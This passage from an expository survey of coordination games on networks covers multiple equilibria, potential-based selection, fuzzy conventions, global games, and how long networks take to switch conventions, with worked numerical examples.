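On the four-neighbour graph, varied thresholds can allow cascades at a higher average threshold. Cascades there require 3F(1/4) > 1, so more than a third of the players must be vulnerable. If all players share the same threshold, cascades no longer occur once it exceeds 0.25. If thresholds are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, enough players are vulnerable as long as the mean is below about 0.29.

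### Equilibria between the extremes

A cascade from one adopter leads to only one of a network's equilibria. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (Dall'Asta, 2021) investigated how many others there are and whether they can stop a population from reaching all-1. In its model, a player on action 1 earns 1 for each neighbour who also plays 1, while a player on action 0 earns their own threshold for every neighbour. Thresholds lie between 0 and 1, so all-1 is the best outcome for everyone.

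The simplest case is a random graph in which every player has three neighbours and a threshold of 0.4. A player then prefers action 1 if at least two neighbours use it. Suppose the players around a closed loop use action 1 and everyone else uses action 0. Each player on the loop has two neighbours on it, so none of them wants to switch. If no outsider has more than one neighbour on the loop, the outsiders don't want to switch either, and the state is an equilibrium. A large random graph contains many long loops, which can overlap and combine in many ways. Dall'Asta calculated that the number of equilibria grows exponentially with the number of players, and that they cover every share of adopters from none to all.

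With four neighbours and a common threshold of 0.35, players still need two neighbours on action 1 to use it, but players on action 0 now need three neighbours on action 0 to keep using it. Loops can still support action 1, but action 0 survives only in groups where everyone has three neighbours inside the group. Small groups in a random graph almost never have that many internal links, so there are no equilibria in which only a few players use action 0. Dall'Asta found a continuous range of equilibria with low to moderate adoption of action 1, and no others except the one in which everyone uses it.

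Best responses from a random starting state often end in that lower range. The final share of adopters rises gradually with the initial share up to a critical point, beyond which everyone adopts. At the equilibria where players get stuck, many are close to indifferent and would switch if one more neighbour adopted.

Players with different thresholds still have a potential, as long as a link matters equally to the players at both ends:

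Φ = (edges with both ends on 1) − (the sum, over players on 1, of threshold × number of neighbours)

As before, Φ changes by exactly what a switching player gains, so logit response still favours the states with the highest potential. Dall'Asta found that on the four-neighbour graph, when thresholds do not vary too much, the stochastically stable state has full or nearly full adoption whenever the mean threshold is below 1/2. Cascades from one player stop occurring at a mean threshold well below 1/2.

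A stochastically stable state can be hard to reach. When thresholds have a mean of 0.32 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a single adopter no longer sets off a global cascade. Most equilibria with few adopters have a lower potential than the lowest equilibrium, but some have a higher one, and logit players in simulations eventually moved to states with more adopters. At a mean of 0.45, every departure Dall'Asta examined from the lowest equilibrium first reduced the potential. Players who make occasional mistakes can then stay near that equilibrium for a long time, even though nearly full adoption is stochastically stable.

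Learning from experience does not necessarily lift a population out of low adoption. Dall'Asta simulated reinforcement learning, in which players keep a running score of what each action would have earned and usually choose the one with the higher score. When fewer than 1 per cent started on action 1 and memories were long, the population reached full adoption only at mean thresholds low enough for an ordinary cascade. With no memory, the same rule becomes logit response. Players who averaged over fewer rounds before updating their scores made noisier choices and escaped from low adoption more easily.

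The effect of adding links depends on how people's thresholds change. When Dall'Asta raised the average number of neighbours from six to ten and kept the threshold at 0.3, full adoption required a larger initial share of adopters. When the threshold also fell to 0.18, so that a typical player still needed about two adopting neighbours, the range of low equilibria shrank and full adoption became easier. More triangles among neighbours also shrank that range, because adopters who share neighbours reinforce one another.

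The results on the potential, its role under logit response and the search for the highest and lowest equilibria are proved. The exponential counts, the gap below all-1 and the stochastically stable states for varied thresholds come from the cavity method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials. It treats a player's neighbours as independent once that player is removed, which is exact on a tree but approximate on a graph with loops. Dall'Asta calls the methods non-rigorous and suspects that the upper part of the range of equilibria may need a more refined version. The results on best responses and learning come mainly from simulations of 10,000 to 50,000 players.

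### When no neighbour matters much

When people have only three or four neighbours, the thresholds of those neighbours make a large difference. Pęski (2025), in *Random utility coordination games on networks*, studied networks where everyone has so many neighbours that no single one has much influence. Each player's threshold is drawn independently from the same distribution F, and nobody has vastly more neighbours than anyone else.

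Because people in such a population will not all act alike, Pęski defines a fuzzy convention x as a state in which almost everyone with a threshold below x plays action 1 and almost everyone with a threshold above x plays action 0. Neighbours may choose differently, but for nearly every player, the share of neighbours playing action 1 is about F(x). This state can be an equilibrium only if x = F(x), so the candidates are the crossings that Granovetter found for a crowd.

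When there are several crossings, Pęski's criterion generally selects one. Line up the players from the lowest threshold to the highest, and let t(y) be the threshold of the player who is a share y of the way along. The selected outcome x* is the value of x that maximises

∫₀ˣ (y − t(y)) dy.

The integral is the potential, scaled so that it does not depend on population size, of a large mixed population in which the share x with the lowest thresholds plays action 1. The y part gives x²/2, which measures the matches on action 1, and the t(y) part sums the thresholds of the people who play action 1. On a graph of F, the integral is the area between the curve and the 45-degree line, taken as positive where the curve is above the line and negative where it is below.

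If everyone has the same threshold q, the integral is x²/2 − qx. It equals 0 at x = 0 and 1/2 − q at x = 1, and its maximum over this range is always at one end. The criterion therefore selects all-1 when q is below 1/2, as risk dominance does. Pęski calls the general version random-utility dominance, since economists use "random utility" for preferences that vary by chance from person to person.

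In his numerical example, 30 per cent of people always play action 1 and another 30 per cent always play action 0. The remaining 40 per cent share a threshold of either 0.55 or 0.4. Both cases have stable crossings at 0.3, where the middle group plays 0, and at 0.7, where it plays 1. To compare them, take the integral from 0.3 to 0.7:

| Threshold of the middle group | Integral from 0.3 to 0.7 | Selected share on action 1 |
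|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 − 0.22 = −0.02 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 0.20 − 0.16 = +0.04 | 70% |

The 0.20 is the integral of y, and the number after the minus sign is the threshold multiplied by the size of the middle group. The higher crossing prevails if the people who switch between the two crossings have an average threshold below the crossings' midpoint, which is 0.5 here.

The midpoint moves if the committed groups differ in size. Suppose 30 per cent always play action 1, only 10 per cent always play action 0, and the other 60 per cent have a threshold of 0.55. The crossings are at 0.3 and 0.9, with a midpoint of 0.6, and the integral between them is 0.36 − 0.33 = +0.03. The criterion selects the equilibrium in which 90 per cent play action 1, although action 0 is risk-dominant for each person in the middle group considered alone.

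### An equilibrium near x* on every such network

Pęski proved that if x* is the only maximiser of the integral and each neighbour's weight is small enough, then for nearly all draws of the thresholds, every network of this kind has an equilibrium close to the fuzzy convention x*. In that equilibrium, all but a tiny share of players act according to whether their threshold is below x*. With small enough weights, the probability that such an equilibrium exists is as close to 1 as we like, and the share of exceptions is as close to 0. As in his 2010 theorem on equally likely mistakes, the shape of the network does not affect which outcome the criterion selects.

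The proof shows that the state with the highest potential, which is always an equilibrium, must be close to x*. A player who sees a share b of neighbours on action 1 plays it with probability F(b). If two linked players see shares b and c, both play action 1 with probability of about F(b) × F(c), which is at most the average of F(b)² and F(c)². Replacing the product with that average gives an upper bound on the potential, with a separate term for each player. Each player's term is the potential of a mixed population in which everyone sees the same share as that player, and it is highest when that share is x*. Any equilibrium in which many players see a noticeably different share must therefore have a lower potential than the fuzzy convention x*.

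The hard part is to justify replacing actual thresholds with averages. The law of large numbers justifies this for a single state fixed in advance. But N players have 2^N possible states, and some may happen to fit the actual thresholds unusually well. Pęski therefore groups states in which players see nearly the same shares of adopters. When neighbourhoods are large, the number of groups grows much more slowly than the number of states, so the law of large numbers can apply to all the groups at once.

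Because x* has the highest potential, logit response favours it in the long run on all these networks. Philip Neary had already shown in 2012 that, in a population with two kinds of people, rare mistakes can select an equilibrium in which each kind plays a different action.

The theorem allows other equilibria. In a network of ten large groups with no ties between them, where everyone in a group is a neighbour of everyone else in it, each group can settle at either 30 or 70 per cent with the thresholds of the example. The overall share on action 1 can then be 30, 34, 38 and so on up to 70 per cent. Pęski (2021) proved in *Fuzzy Conventions*, an earlier version of the work, that if each neighbour has little weight, no equilibrium has an average share noticeably below the lowest crossing or above the highest. An observer who saw 80 per cent on action 1 could therefore reject the thresholds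 in the example without knowing anything else about the network. If F has only one crossing, every equilibrium on every such network has an average close to it.

### Why a city has only one outcome

Whether the other equilibria exist depends on how much the neighbourhoods of connected people overlap. Pęski simulated the example on two networks, each with about 60,000 people who had about 120 neighbours on average. One was a random graph. In the other, which he calls a city, people lived on a grid and interacted with everyone in an 11-by-11 square around them. For each draw of thresholds, he found the highest and lowest equilibria.

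| Network | Threshold of the middle group | Lowest equilibrium | Highest equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph | 0.55 | about 30% | about 70% |
| Random graph | 0.4 | about 30% | about 70% |
| City | 0.55 | about 30% | about 30% in most draws |
| City | 0.4 | about 70% | about 70% |

The starting point determines which of the two crossings people reach on the random graph, as it does in a mixed population, but it hardly matters in the city.

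In the city, a straight boundary might separate a district where 70 per cent play action 1 from a district where 30 per cent do. Someone living just inside the 30 per cent district has 55 neighbours across the boundary and 65 on the same side, so about 48 per cent of their neighbours play action 1. If the middle group's threshold is 0.4, its members there switch to action 1, and the 70 per cent district expands. Just inside the 70 per cent district, the share is about 52 per cent. If the threshold is 0.55, middle-group members there switch to action 0, and the 30 per cent district expands. A random graph has no such boundary, because the neighbours of those who switch are scattered across the network.

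The same argument works for any distribution of thresholds, even if the share on action 1 changes gradually from one district to the other. Because neighbourhoods extend equally far in both directions, the shares that people see average out at the midpoint between the two districts' shares, if each place is weighted by how much the share changes there. The boundary stays where it is only if the people on the point of switching at each place have thresholds equal to the share they see. Their thresholds must then average the midpoint too, which makes the integral between the two crossings zero. If the integral is not zero, the boundary moves in favour of the crossing with the higher integral.

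This resembles the spread of action 1 from a large disk in Blume's model, except that the initial group appears by chance. In a large enough city, some district will consist entirely of people who always play action 0, and another entirely of people who always play action 1. The theorem requires both kinds of people to exist when x* is strictly between 0 and 1, but only people who always play x* when x* is 0 or 1.

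In a city of 60,000, such districts are too rare, and change has to begin with smaller chance events. This may explain why the highest equilibrium did not always fall to 30 per cent when the threshold was 0.55. At 70 per cent adoption, a member of the middle group has 84 adopting neighbours on average and needs 66. By a rough calculation, only a few of the group's 24,000 members would have fewer than 66. With a threshold of 0.4 and 30 per cent adoption, members of the middle group have 36 adopting neighbours on average and need 48, and a few hundred would have enough by chance.

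Districts of committed people can also stop a boundary that is already moving. On a line, as in Ellison's ring, a long enough run of people who always play action 1 stops action 0 from spreading past them, and a long line is certain to contain such runs. On a grid, the boundary can go around them unless unusual districts form a closed barrier. Pęski used percolation theory to show that such a barrier is very unlikely when neighbourhoods are large. Ordinary districts then form one connected region that covers almost the whole city, and the boundary can move through it.

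In a large enough city with large enough neighbourhoods, every equilibrium is therefore close to x* with probability near 1. If players choose their best responses one at a time, they then end up close to x* from any starting state, without anyone making a mistake.

The argument depends on thresholds being independent of where people live. If people with similar tastes live near one another, each district can have its own distribution of thresholds and its own x*. Pęski leaves this case open, along with networks in which people have few neighbours. In such sparse networks, as on Dall'Asta's graphs, a single neighbour can determine what a player does.

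Suppose an analyst knows the distribution of thresholds but not the network, and wants to predict each person's action from that person's threshold alone. The prediction should be close to some equilibrium on every network in which no neighbour has much weight. Pęski used the two theorems to show that the only prediction that meets this requirement is that people play action 1 when their threshold is below x*. It meets the requirement because every such network has an equilibrium of this form, and all other predictions fail because a large city has no other kind of equilibrium.

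## What players know about payoffs and about the network (1993–2022)

Mistakes determine which convention prevails by repeatedly moving a population out of its current one. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) shows that two players who choose only once and never make mistakes also reach the risk-dominant outcome if they are slightly uncertain about the payoffs.

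### A slightly blurred payoff

Two players decide separately whether to invest (action 1) or not (action 0). A player who invests gets θ if the other also invests and θ − 1 if not, and a player who doesn't invest gets 0. The threshold of investing is q = 1 − θ, so investing is risk-dominant when θ is above 1/2. If both players know θ exactly, they always invest when θ is above 1 and never invest when it is below 0. When θ is between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria, one in which both invest and one in which neither does.

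Now suppose each player sees a private signal equal to θ plus a small error. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) works through this example with normally distributed errors and no prior reason to expect one value of θ over another. A player with signal x expects θ to be x on average, and thinks the other player's signal is equally likely to be above or below x.

Suppose the difference between the two players' signals has a standard deviation of 0.1. A player with a signal below 0 expects to lose by investing, whatever the other does, and stays out. If a player's signal is 0.05, there is a 31 per cent chance that the other's signal is below 0 and the other stays out. The expected payoff from investing is then at most 0.05 − 0.31 = −0.26, so this player stays out too. The same calculation rules out investing at every signal below 0.12.

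Both players can work this out, so a player with a signal of 0.15 must expect the other to stay out at any signal below 0.12. This makes investing a bad choice at signals up to 0.20. Further rounds of this reasoning raise the limit to 0.26, 0.31 and 0.35, and it approaches 1/2. The same reasoning works downwards from signals above 1, where each player invests whatever the other does. Players therefore also invest above 0.88, then above 0.80, and eventually at any signal above 1/2.

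A player whose signal is exactly 1/2 thinks the other is equally likely to invest or not, so expects to gain nothing by investing. Harsanyi and Selten had used even odds as a test of risk dominance, but here the players arrive at those odds by reasoning about each other. Smaller errors in the signals mean more rounds of elimination but lead to the same cutoff. If θ is 0.4 and the errors are tiny, neither player invests, even though both are practically certain that joint investment would pay each of them 0.4.

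The errors have to be private for the equilibrium to be unique. Morris and Shin show that if everyone also sees a public forecast of θ, there can again be several equilibria unless the private signals are precise enough relative to the forecast.

### Beliefs as links

Players refuse to invest at signals where investing is never the better choice, and this refusal spreads to nearby signals, much as an action spreads along a ring. Morris (1997), in *Interaction Games*, showed that the two arguments are the same. He treats each signal a player might receive, called a type, as a separate point on a graph. A link joins two types that can occur together, and its weight is the probability that they do. A type's expected payoff is then a weighted sum over its links, as a player on a network adds up the payoffs from neighbours. A player of a given type must also choose one action for all of that type's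 links, because the player doesn't know the other player's type.

Suppose investing costs 2 and returns 3 if the other player also invests and conditions are favourable. Ann receives a signal of 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and conditions are unfavourable for her only at 0. They are always favourable for Ben. His signal is either the same as Ann's or one lower, with equal probability, and if Ann's is 0, "one lower" means 2. Linking the types that can meet gives a ring of six:

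Ann 0 – Ben 0 – Ann 1 – Ben 1 – Ann 2 – Ben 2 – back to Ann 0

Each player earns 1 if both invest and loses 2 by investing alone, so a player needs to be at least two-thirds sure of the other to invest. Ann doesn't invest at signal 0. At signal 0, Ben thinks there is an even chance that Ann's signal is also 0, so he doesn't invest either. At signal 1, Ann thinks there is an even chance that Ben's signal is 0, so she doesn't invest, and the same reasoning applies around the ring until nobody invests at any signal. Nobody would ever invest even with 1,000 possible signals each, when conditions would be unfavourable only once in a thousand times.

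The same diagram also describes a network of six people in a circle, one of whom never invests. Each of the others stays out if at least 1/3 of their neighbours do, so staying out spreads from the person who never invests to everyone.

| With private information | On a network |
|---|---|
| One possible signal of a player | One player |
| Probability of facing each signal of the other player | Share of interactions with each neighbour |
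| A signal at which investing never pays | A player who never invests |
| Ruling out choices round by round | Spread by best responses |
| Common p-belief | A p-cohesive group |

Dov Monderer and Dov Samet introduced common p-belief in 1989. An event is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on. In a p-cohesive group of types, each type assigns probability at least p to facing another member of the group. Joint investment is safe within such a group if p is high enough, for the same reason that a close-knit community can keep its action when outsiders change theirs. On Ann and Ben's ring, any group that leaves out Ann's signal 0 is at most 1/2-cohesive, but investors need two thirds.

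A network can be read as a game between two people with private information only if its players fall into two sets and every link runs between the sets, because two types of the same person never play each other. Morris found that this restriction makes no difference for most purposes. The probabilities that correspond to the links must also add up to one, which is impossible if an infinite network has infinitely many equally weighted links.

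Morris and Shin translate their first example in the opposite direction, into a game without uncertainty. Players live along a line, and each player's location replaces θ in the payoff. Each player gives nearby players the same weights that the uncertain player gave the other's possible signals. Players below 1/2 stay out and those above it invest. Known differences between neighbours can therefore lead to a single outcome, as private errors do in the original example, and much as differences in thresholds do in Pęski's city.

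### Knowing who else is willing

In Chwe's *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (2000), the network determines what people know about each other, while payoffs depend on the whole population. Each person is either willing or unwilling to join a protest and knows only whether their neighbours are willing. In the model as presented in the lecture notes *Play on networks 3* (2005), a willing person who takes part gains 1 if the total number of participants reaches their threshold and loses 1 if it doesn't.

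Suppose four people form a square, A–B–C–D–A. All are willing to protest, and each has a threshold of three participants, including themselves. Each person knows that they and their two neighbours are willing, which is enough people for a successful protest. Suppose also that, before learning about their neighbours, they thought each person had an independent 40 per cent chance of being willing.

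A can't see C. If C were unwilling, B would know only that A and B were willing, and would need D, who is willing with probability 0.4. That is too risky for B, and D would stay at home for the same reason. A's participation can therefore succeed only if C is willing, and the 40 per cent chance of that is not enough. Everyone reasons the same way, so nobody protests.

Three people who are all linked to one another don't have this problem. Each knows that all three are willing, knows that the others know it, and so on, so they can protest together. Moving one link of the square produces such a triangle, with the fourth person linked to one corner, so three people can protest even though the network still has four links. Adding a diagonal to the square instead puts everyone in a triangle, and all four can take part.

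Chwe asked which networks allow everyone to take part when all are willing, whatever their prior beliefs about one another. The networks that do this without a superfluous link are hierarchies of cliques, which are groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else. If the thresholds are 2, 2, 4 and 4, the two people with threshold 2 form the first clique. The other two form a second clique and also know that both members of the first are willing. Later participants learn about earlier ones through the links between cliques, and the links within a clique create common knowledge.

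Under best responses, a crowd in which everyone has a threshold of 3 never starts to protest, because nobody will go first, but the people in Chwe's triangle can all start at once. Chwe argues in a related paper, *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action*, that bandwagon models overstate how fragile collective action is. In that paper's model, people tell their neighbours their thresholds.

Common knowledge is harder to reach when neighbours share noisy evidence. In *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang, 2026), a risky action pays only if conditions are good and all of a person's neighbours take it too. Each person sees every signal about conditions within r steps of them on the network. As r grows, everyone becomes almost certain whether conditions are good. Even so, on an infinite line nobody ever takes the risky action if the confidence it requires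 is high enough. On a square grid, when r is large and conditions are good, people can nearly always take it together.

On the line, each neighbour sees only one signal that you don't, however large r is. You can't predict that signal, and the doubt it causes spreads from neighbour to neighbour. On the grid, the number of signals that only your neighbour sees grows in proportion to r, so their average becomes predictable as r increases. This comparison reverses the one for best responses, where an action spreads more easily on the line than on the grid, but the cause is the same because doubt also spreads more easily along a line.

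### Knowing only one's number of links

People often know roughly how many others they deal with, but not who those people will be. In the 2007 model of Jackson and Yariv, in *Diffusion of Behavior and Equilibrium Properties in Network Games*, each player knows their own number of links and expects neighbours to behave like the population at large. Let x be the probability that a neighbour adopts action 1, v(d, x) the benefit of adopting for someone with d neighbours, and F the distribution of adoption costs. If a share p_d of players have d neighbours and the average number is z, the equilibrium condition, which Sadler, in *Economics of Networks Diffusion Part 1*, sets out, is

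x = Σ (d p_d / z) F(v(d, x)).

The factor d p_d/z is the chance that a neighbour has d links, as in Watts's cascades. F(v(d, x)) is the share of players with d links who find adoption worth the cost. The same equation describes a population in which everyone meets new neighbours each period and responds to the previous period's adoption. Some solutions are stable and others unstable, as with Granovetter's crossings. Jackson and Yariv call the unstable ones tipping points.

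Jackson and Yariv (2005), in *Diffusion on Social Networks*, give a case that can be solved by hand. Suppose everyone has d neighbours, each adopting neighbour adds the same amount to a player's benefit, and the ratio of that amount to the player's cost is spread evenly between 0 and 2. If each neighbour adopts with probability x, a player adopts when this ratio is at least 1/(dx), which is true of a share 1 − 1/(2dx) of players. In equilibrium this share equals x, so x(1 − x) = 1/(2d), which has two solutions.

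| Neighbours per player | Tipping point | Final adoption above it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21% | 79% |
| 4 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 9% | 91% |

If initial adoption is below the tipping point, it falls to zero. Adding links lowers the tipping point here because players respond to the number of neighbours who adopt. If they responded only to the share, d would drop out of the equation and extra links would have no effect. More generally, if people with more links are at least as inclined to adopt at any x, a shift towards more links lowers the tipping points and raises the stable levels.

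Watts's players also respond to shares, but they react to their actual neighbours, so adding links can stop his cascades. Jackson and Yariv's players react to an average, which a single adopter in a large population hardly changes. *Unstable diffusion in social networks* (2021) cites tests showing that such averages can be inaccurate, especially near the points where the size of cascades changes abruptly.

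### Groups with a common cutoff

Leister, Zenou and Zhou (2022), in *Social Connectedness and Local Contagion*, study a fixed network that everyone knows, where each player observes the payoff parameter θ with a small private error. In the simplest version, adopting action 1 yields θ plus 1 for each neighbour who adopts, and not adopting yields 0. As the errors vanish, only one equilibrium remains, in which each player adopts when θ is above a personal cutoff. Linked players with the same cutoff belong to the same coordination set.

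At the cutoff, a player is indifferent, so the expected number of adopting neighbours must equal −θ. To find that number, take two linked players, A and B, with cutoffs a and b. When A's signal equals a, B adopts if B's error exceeds A's by at least b − a. When B's signal equals b, A adopts if B's error exceeds A's by no more than b − a. One of these conditions must hold, so the probability A assigns to B adopting and the probability B assigns to A adopting add up to 1.

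Each link inside a coordination set therefore adds 1 to the sum of its members' expected numbers of adopting neighbours. A link to a player with a lower cutoff also adds 1, because that player is certain to adopt, and a link to a player with a higher cutoff adds nothing. Dividing the sum by the number of members gives −θ at the common cutoff.

The algorithm finds the sets one at a time, starting with the group that has the most internal links per member, or the largest such group if there is a tie. It then picks the group of remaining players with the most links per member, counting links within the group and to players already chosen, and repeats this step until no players are left.

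One of their examples has four core players, all linked to one another, and four outer players, each linked to a different core player.

| Candidate for the first set | Internal links | Links per member |
|---|---|---|
| Three core players | 3 | 1 |
| Four core players | 6 | 1.5 |
| Four core players and one outer player | 7 | 1.4 |
| All eight | 10 | 1.25 |

The core adopts first, with a cutoff of −1.5. The four outer players each have one link to the core and none to each other, so their cutoff is −1. When θ is between −1.5 and −1, only the core adopts.

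The network of two groups of four joined by a bridge gives a different result. Each group has 1.5 internal links per member, but all eight players together have 13/8, or 1.625. The eight therefore form a single coordination set and adopt together when θ is above −1.625. At θ = −1.6, a player adopts only if at least two neighbours do, as at q = 0.4 in the original game, and the same four equilibria exist. But when players observe θ with private errors, everyone adopts at −1.6 and nobody does at −1.7.

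Leister and colleagues show that the selected equilibrium is the one with the highest potential, which logit response also favours in the long run. If the benefit depends on the share of neighbours who adopt instead of their number, all players have the same cutoff on any network. Adding up the links as before shows that players at this cutoff need exactly half their neighbours to adopt, so the risk-dominant convention prevails. When the number matters instead, core and outer players have different cutoffs only because core players have more neighbours to gain from.

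A small subsidy affects only the coordination set of the person who receives it. Paying one core player 0.1 to adopt lowers the cutoff of all four core players by 0.025 and leaves the outer players' cutoff unchanged. The authors acknowledge a general objection by Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz, who showed in 2007 that other small doubts about what players believe can select other equilibria. The result therefore depends on the kind of disturbance, which was also Bergin and Lipman's objection to models of mistakes.

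### When players can see their neighbours

Players in these global games choose once, without seeing what anyone else does. On most networks, people can watch their neighbours and revise their choices. Suppose all eight players are on action 0 when θ is −1.6. Each player sees the neighbours' choices instead of guessing them from a private signal. Adopting alone would lose about 1.6, so everyone stays on action 0, although the global game predicts that they all adopt. Its prediction fits a new, simultaneous choice better than an established convention. If the players start at the selected equilibrium, seeing one another gives them no reason to leave it.

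Koh, Li and Uzui (2025), in *Inertial Coordination Games*, studied an intermediate case in a large population without a network. People choose every period, and the risky action pays more if more people took it in the previous period. They learn about the underlying payoff over time but don't see past choices exactly. Koh and colleagues proved that the risk-dominant action prevails from any starting point if the precision of people's beliefs, the inverse of their variance, grows more slowly than the square of time. If precision grows faster, the initial choices can decide the outcome permanently.

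The rounds of elimination in the two-player game suggest why. Each round moves the cutoff in proportion to the size of the errors. If people receive one independent signal per period, the standard deviation of their beliefs shrinks like 1/√t, and the sum of the moves grows without bound, so the cutoff can reach the risk-dominant value. If people instead meet at random each period and pool everything they know, the standard deviation shrinks fast enough that the sum is finite, and the cutoff can stop before reaching that value.

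## How long a network takes to change convention (1998–2020)

People whose neighbours all follow a convention leave it only after enough of them happen to make mistakes. Under logit response, the risk-dominant convention is stochastically stable on every graph, but we can't infer from this how long the change takes. The expected wait grows exponentially with the size of a well-mixed population, whereas on Ellison's ring it stays below a bound that doesn't depend on the number of players. Most real networks lie between these extremes.

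### Groups that can hold out alone

In a 1998 book, Peyton Young proposed that change is quick if everyone belongs to a small group that can keep the new action without outside help. He explains the idea in *The Diffusion of Innovations in Social Networks* (Young, 2016), written in 2000. A cohesive group may still be too weak to keep the new action. On the four-neighbour grid at q = 0.4, a two-by-two square on action 1 is 1/2-cohesive, yet one mistake can make it disappear. Young calls this the unravelling problem.

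His condition therefore applies to every part of a group, not just to each member. For any subset of the group, let e be the number of edges that join its players to one another or to the rest of the group, and let D be the sum of its players' neighbour counts. The group is r-close-knit if e is at least rD for every subset. For a single player this is the same as cohesion, but for larger subsets it is stricter, because an edge inside the subset counts once in e and twice in D. For the two-by-two square as a whole, e is 4 and D is 16, so the square is only 1/4-close-knit. Young also draws an irregular group for which e/D is 0.4125 overall but 0.375 for four players who stick out at one end, so at q = 0.4 the group can unravel from that end.

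The condition comes from the potential. Suppose the group is on action 1, everyone else is on action 0, and some subset of the group switches back to action 0. The subset loses e matches on action 1, worth 1 − q each, and gains D − e matches on action 0, worth q each, so the potential changes by qD − e. The potential falls for every subset exactly when the group is r-close-knit for some r above q. When β is large, logit players in such a group spend nearly all their time all on action 1, even if everyone outside stays on action 0 forever. Young (2010), in *The Dynamics of Social Innovation*, calls these groups autonomous.

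A group of m adjacent players on the two-neighbour ring is (1/2 − 1/2m)-close-knit, and so is an m-by-m square of players on the grid. At q = 0.4, m must be more than 5, so an autonomous group needs six players on the ring and a square of 36 on the grid.

Young proved that if every player belongs to an autonomous group of limited size, the waiting time until nearly everyone uses action 1, and is very likely to go on using it, has an upper bound that does not depend on the population. The proof generalises the worst-case argument for the ring. The worst case for a group is that everyone outside it stays on action 0. There are only finitely many ways to connect a limited number of players to one another and to outsiders, so there is a single time T after which any such group is entirely on action 1 with probability of at least, say, 99.99 per cent, even in the worst case. Outsiders who use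 action 1 only make this more likely. Since everyone belongs to a group, the expected share of players on action 0 is at most 0.01 per cent, so the probability that more than 1 per cent are on action 0 is at most 1 per cent.

On a large grid, each of thousands of groups can switch convention independently after a few mistakes by its own members. Adding players creates more groups but does not lengthen the wait for any one group to switch.

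Action 1 can spread even to players who belong to no small close-knit group. Suppose players sit around a rim, each linked to two neighbours and to a hub player in the middle. The hub has so many links that no small group can contain a large share of them. But a long stretch of the rim is nearly 1/3-close-knit, so if q is below 1/3, stretches of the rim adopt action 1 on their own, and the hub follows once enough of them have.

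In Young's simulations at q = 1/3, action 1 reached 99 per cent of players in fewer than 25 revisions per player, on grids and on rings where each player had four neighbours. A player with no adopting neighbours tried action 1 about once in 54 revisions. Most players therefore adopted it well before they would have tried it without an adopting neighbour.

These times depend heavily on how much better the new action is. Suppose a match on the old action pays 1 and a match on the new one pays 1 + g, where g is the payoff gain. Then q = 1/(2 + g), so a gain of 100 per cent corresponds to q = 1/3. In simulations on the grid, innovations with small gains took thousands of revisions per player, while those with gains above 100 per cent took fewer than 20. Young then imagined a series of innovations, each starting when the last had spread. For payoffs to grow by an average of 1 per cent per revision,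 each innovation had to bring a gain of at least 40 per cent, and 3 per cent growth required gains of 80 per cent. He concluded that social institutions tend to improve in large jumps.

### The barrier between two conventions

Close-knit groups give a sufficient condition for quick change. Montanari and Saberi found a measure that also covers slow networks. To leave all-0, a population has to pass through states with a lower potential, and their measure is how far the potential has to fall along the easiest route. Under logit response, a lower potential makes a state exponentially rarer and lengthens the wait to get past it by about the same factor.

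Montanari and Saberi give each player a bias towards action 1 of h = (1 − 2q) × the player's number of neighbours. If C is the number of edges between the two camps, the potential of a state is lower than that of all-0 by half of

C − (the total bias of the players on action 1).

As the players switch to action 1 one at a time, this difference reaches a peak that depends on the order in which they switch. The tilted cutwidth, Γ, is the lowest peak that any order can achieve. Without the bias, Γ would be the graph's ordinary cutwidth, which is the lowest achievable peak in the number of edges between players who have switched and players who have not.

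In the network of two groups of four joined by a bridge, at q = 0.4, ordinary members have a bias of 0.6 and bridge players have a bias of 0.8. The best order starts with the ordinary members of one group.

| Players on action 1 | Edges between camps | Total bias | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| one ordinary member | 3 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| two ordinary members | 4 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| three ordinary members | 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
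| the whole first group | 1 | 2.6 | −1.6 |
| and the second bridge player | 3 | 3.4 | −0.4 |
| and one more | 4 | 4.0 | 0 |
| and two more | 3 | 4.6 | −1.6 |
| everyone | 0 | 5.2 | −5.2 |

The peak is 2.8. No order gives a lower peak, because any two players on action 1 have a difference of at least 2.8. The potential therefore has to fall by 1.4, from 5.2 when everyone plays action 0 to 3.8.

Montanari and Saberi proved that as β grows, the time to reach all-1 grows like exp(2βΓ). Their β is a quarter of the one used so far, so with the earlier β the time grows like exp(βΓ/2), where Γ/2 is the fall in potential. In the example, raising β by one multiplies the time by about four.

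The full theorem covers the worst starting state, which may not be all-0. It applies the same calculation to every part of the network that might still be on action 0 when the rest has switched, and takes the largest result. Here, if the first group switches and a second does not, the second has a barrier of only 1.6, so the largest result is 2.8. The hardest step in the proof shows that the easiest route never requires anyone to switch back to action 0, so it is enough to compare the orders in which people switch to action 1.

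The barriers of the familiar networks at q = 0.4 are very different.

| Network | Γ |
|---|---|
| Ring with two neighbours each, any length | 1.6 |
| Large square grid, any size | 6.4 |
| Mixed population of 100 | 1,608 |
| Mixed population of 200 | 6,416 |

On the ring, the first switch creates two edges between players who have switched and players who have not, and later switches add bias but no more of these edges. On the grid, the difference between edges and bias peaks when a two-by-three rectangle gains a seventh member, with 12 edges between the two groups and a total bias of 5.6. After that, the growing block adds bias faster than edges. In a mixed population, the difference keeps rising until about 40 per cent of the players have switched, and the barrier grows roughly with the square of the population.

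### Which networks are slow

The grid's advantage extends to any network whose players occupy positions in a space of fixed dimension, are not too crowded, and have no links beyond a fixed distance. Montanari and Saberi proved that Γ has an upper limit on all such networks whenever q is below 1/2. As a block of players grows, its boundary becomes small relative to its volume, so the bias eventually outweighs the boundary's effect.

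Random graphs have no compact blocks. Suppose everyone has k neighbours, linked at random, and m connected players are on action 1. Short loops are rare, so the group has about m − 1 internal edges, as a tree would. Its difference is then

(k − 2)m + 2 − (1 − 2q)km = 2(qk − 1)m + 2.

If q is above 1/k, each new adopter raises the barrier. With k = 3 and q = 0.4, it rises by 0.4 per adopter. A random graph has too few groups with many internal edges for any order of switching to avoid this rise, which continues until adopters make up a fixed share of the population. Montanari and Saberi's condition for a barrier at least proportional to the population, h < k − 2, is equivalent to q > 1/k.

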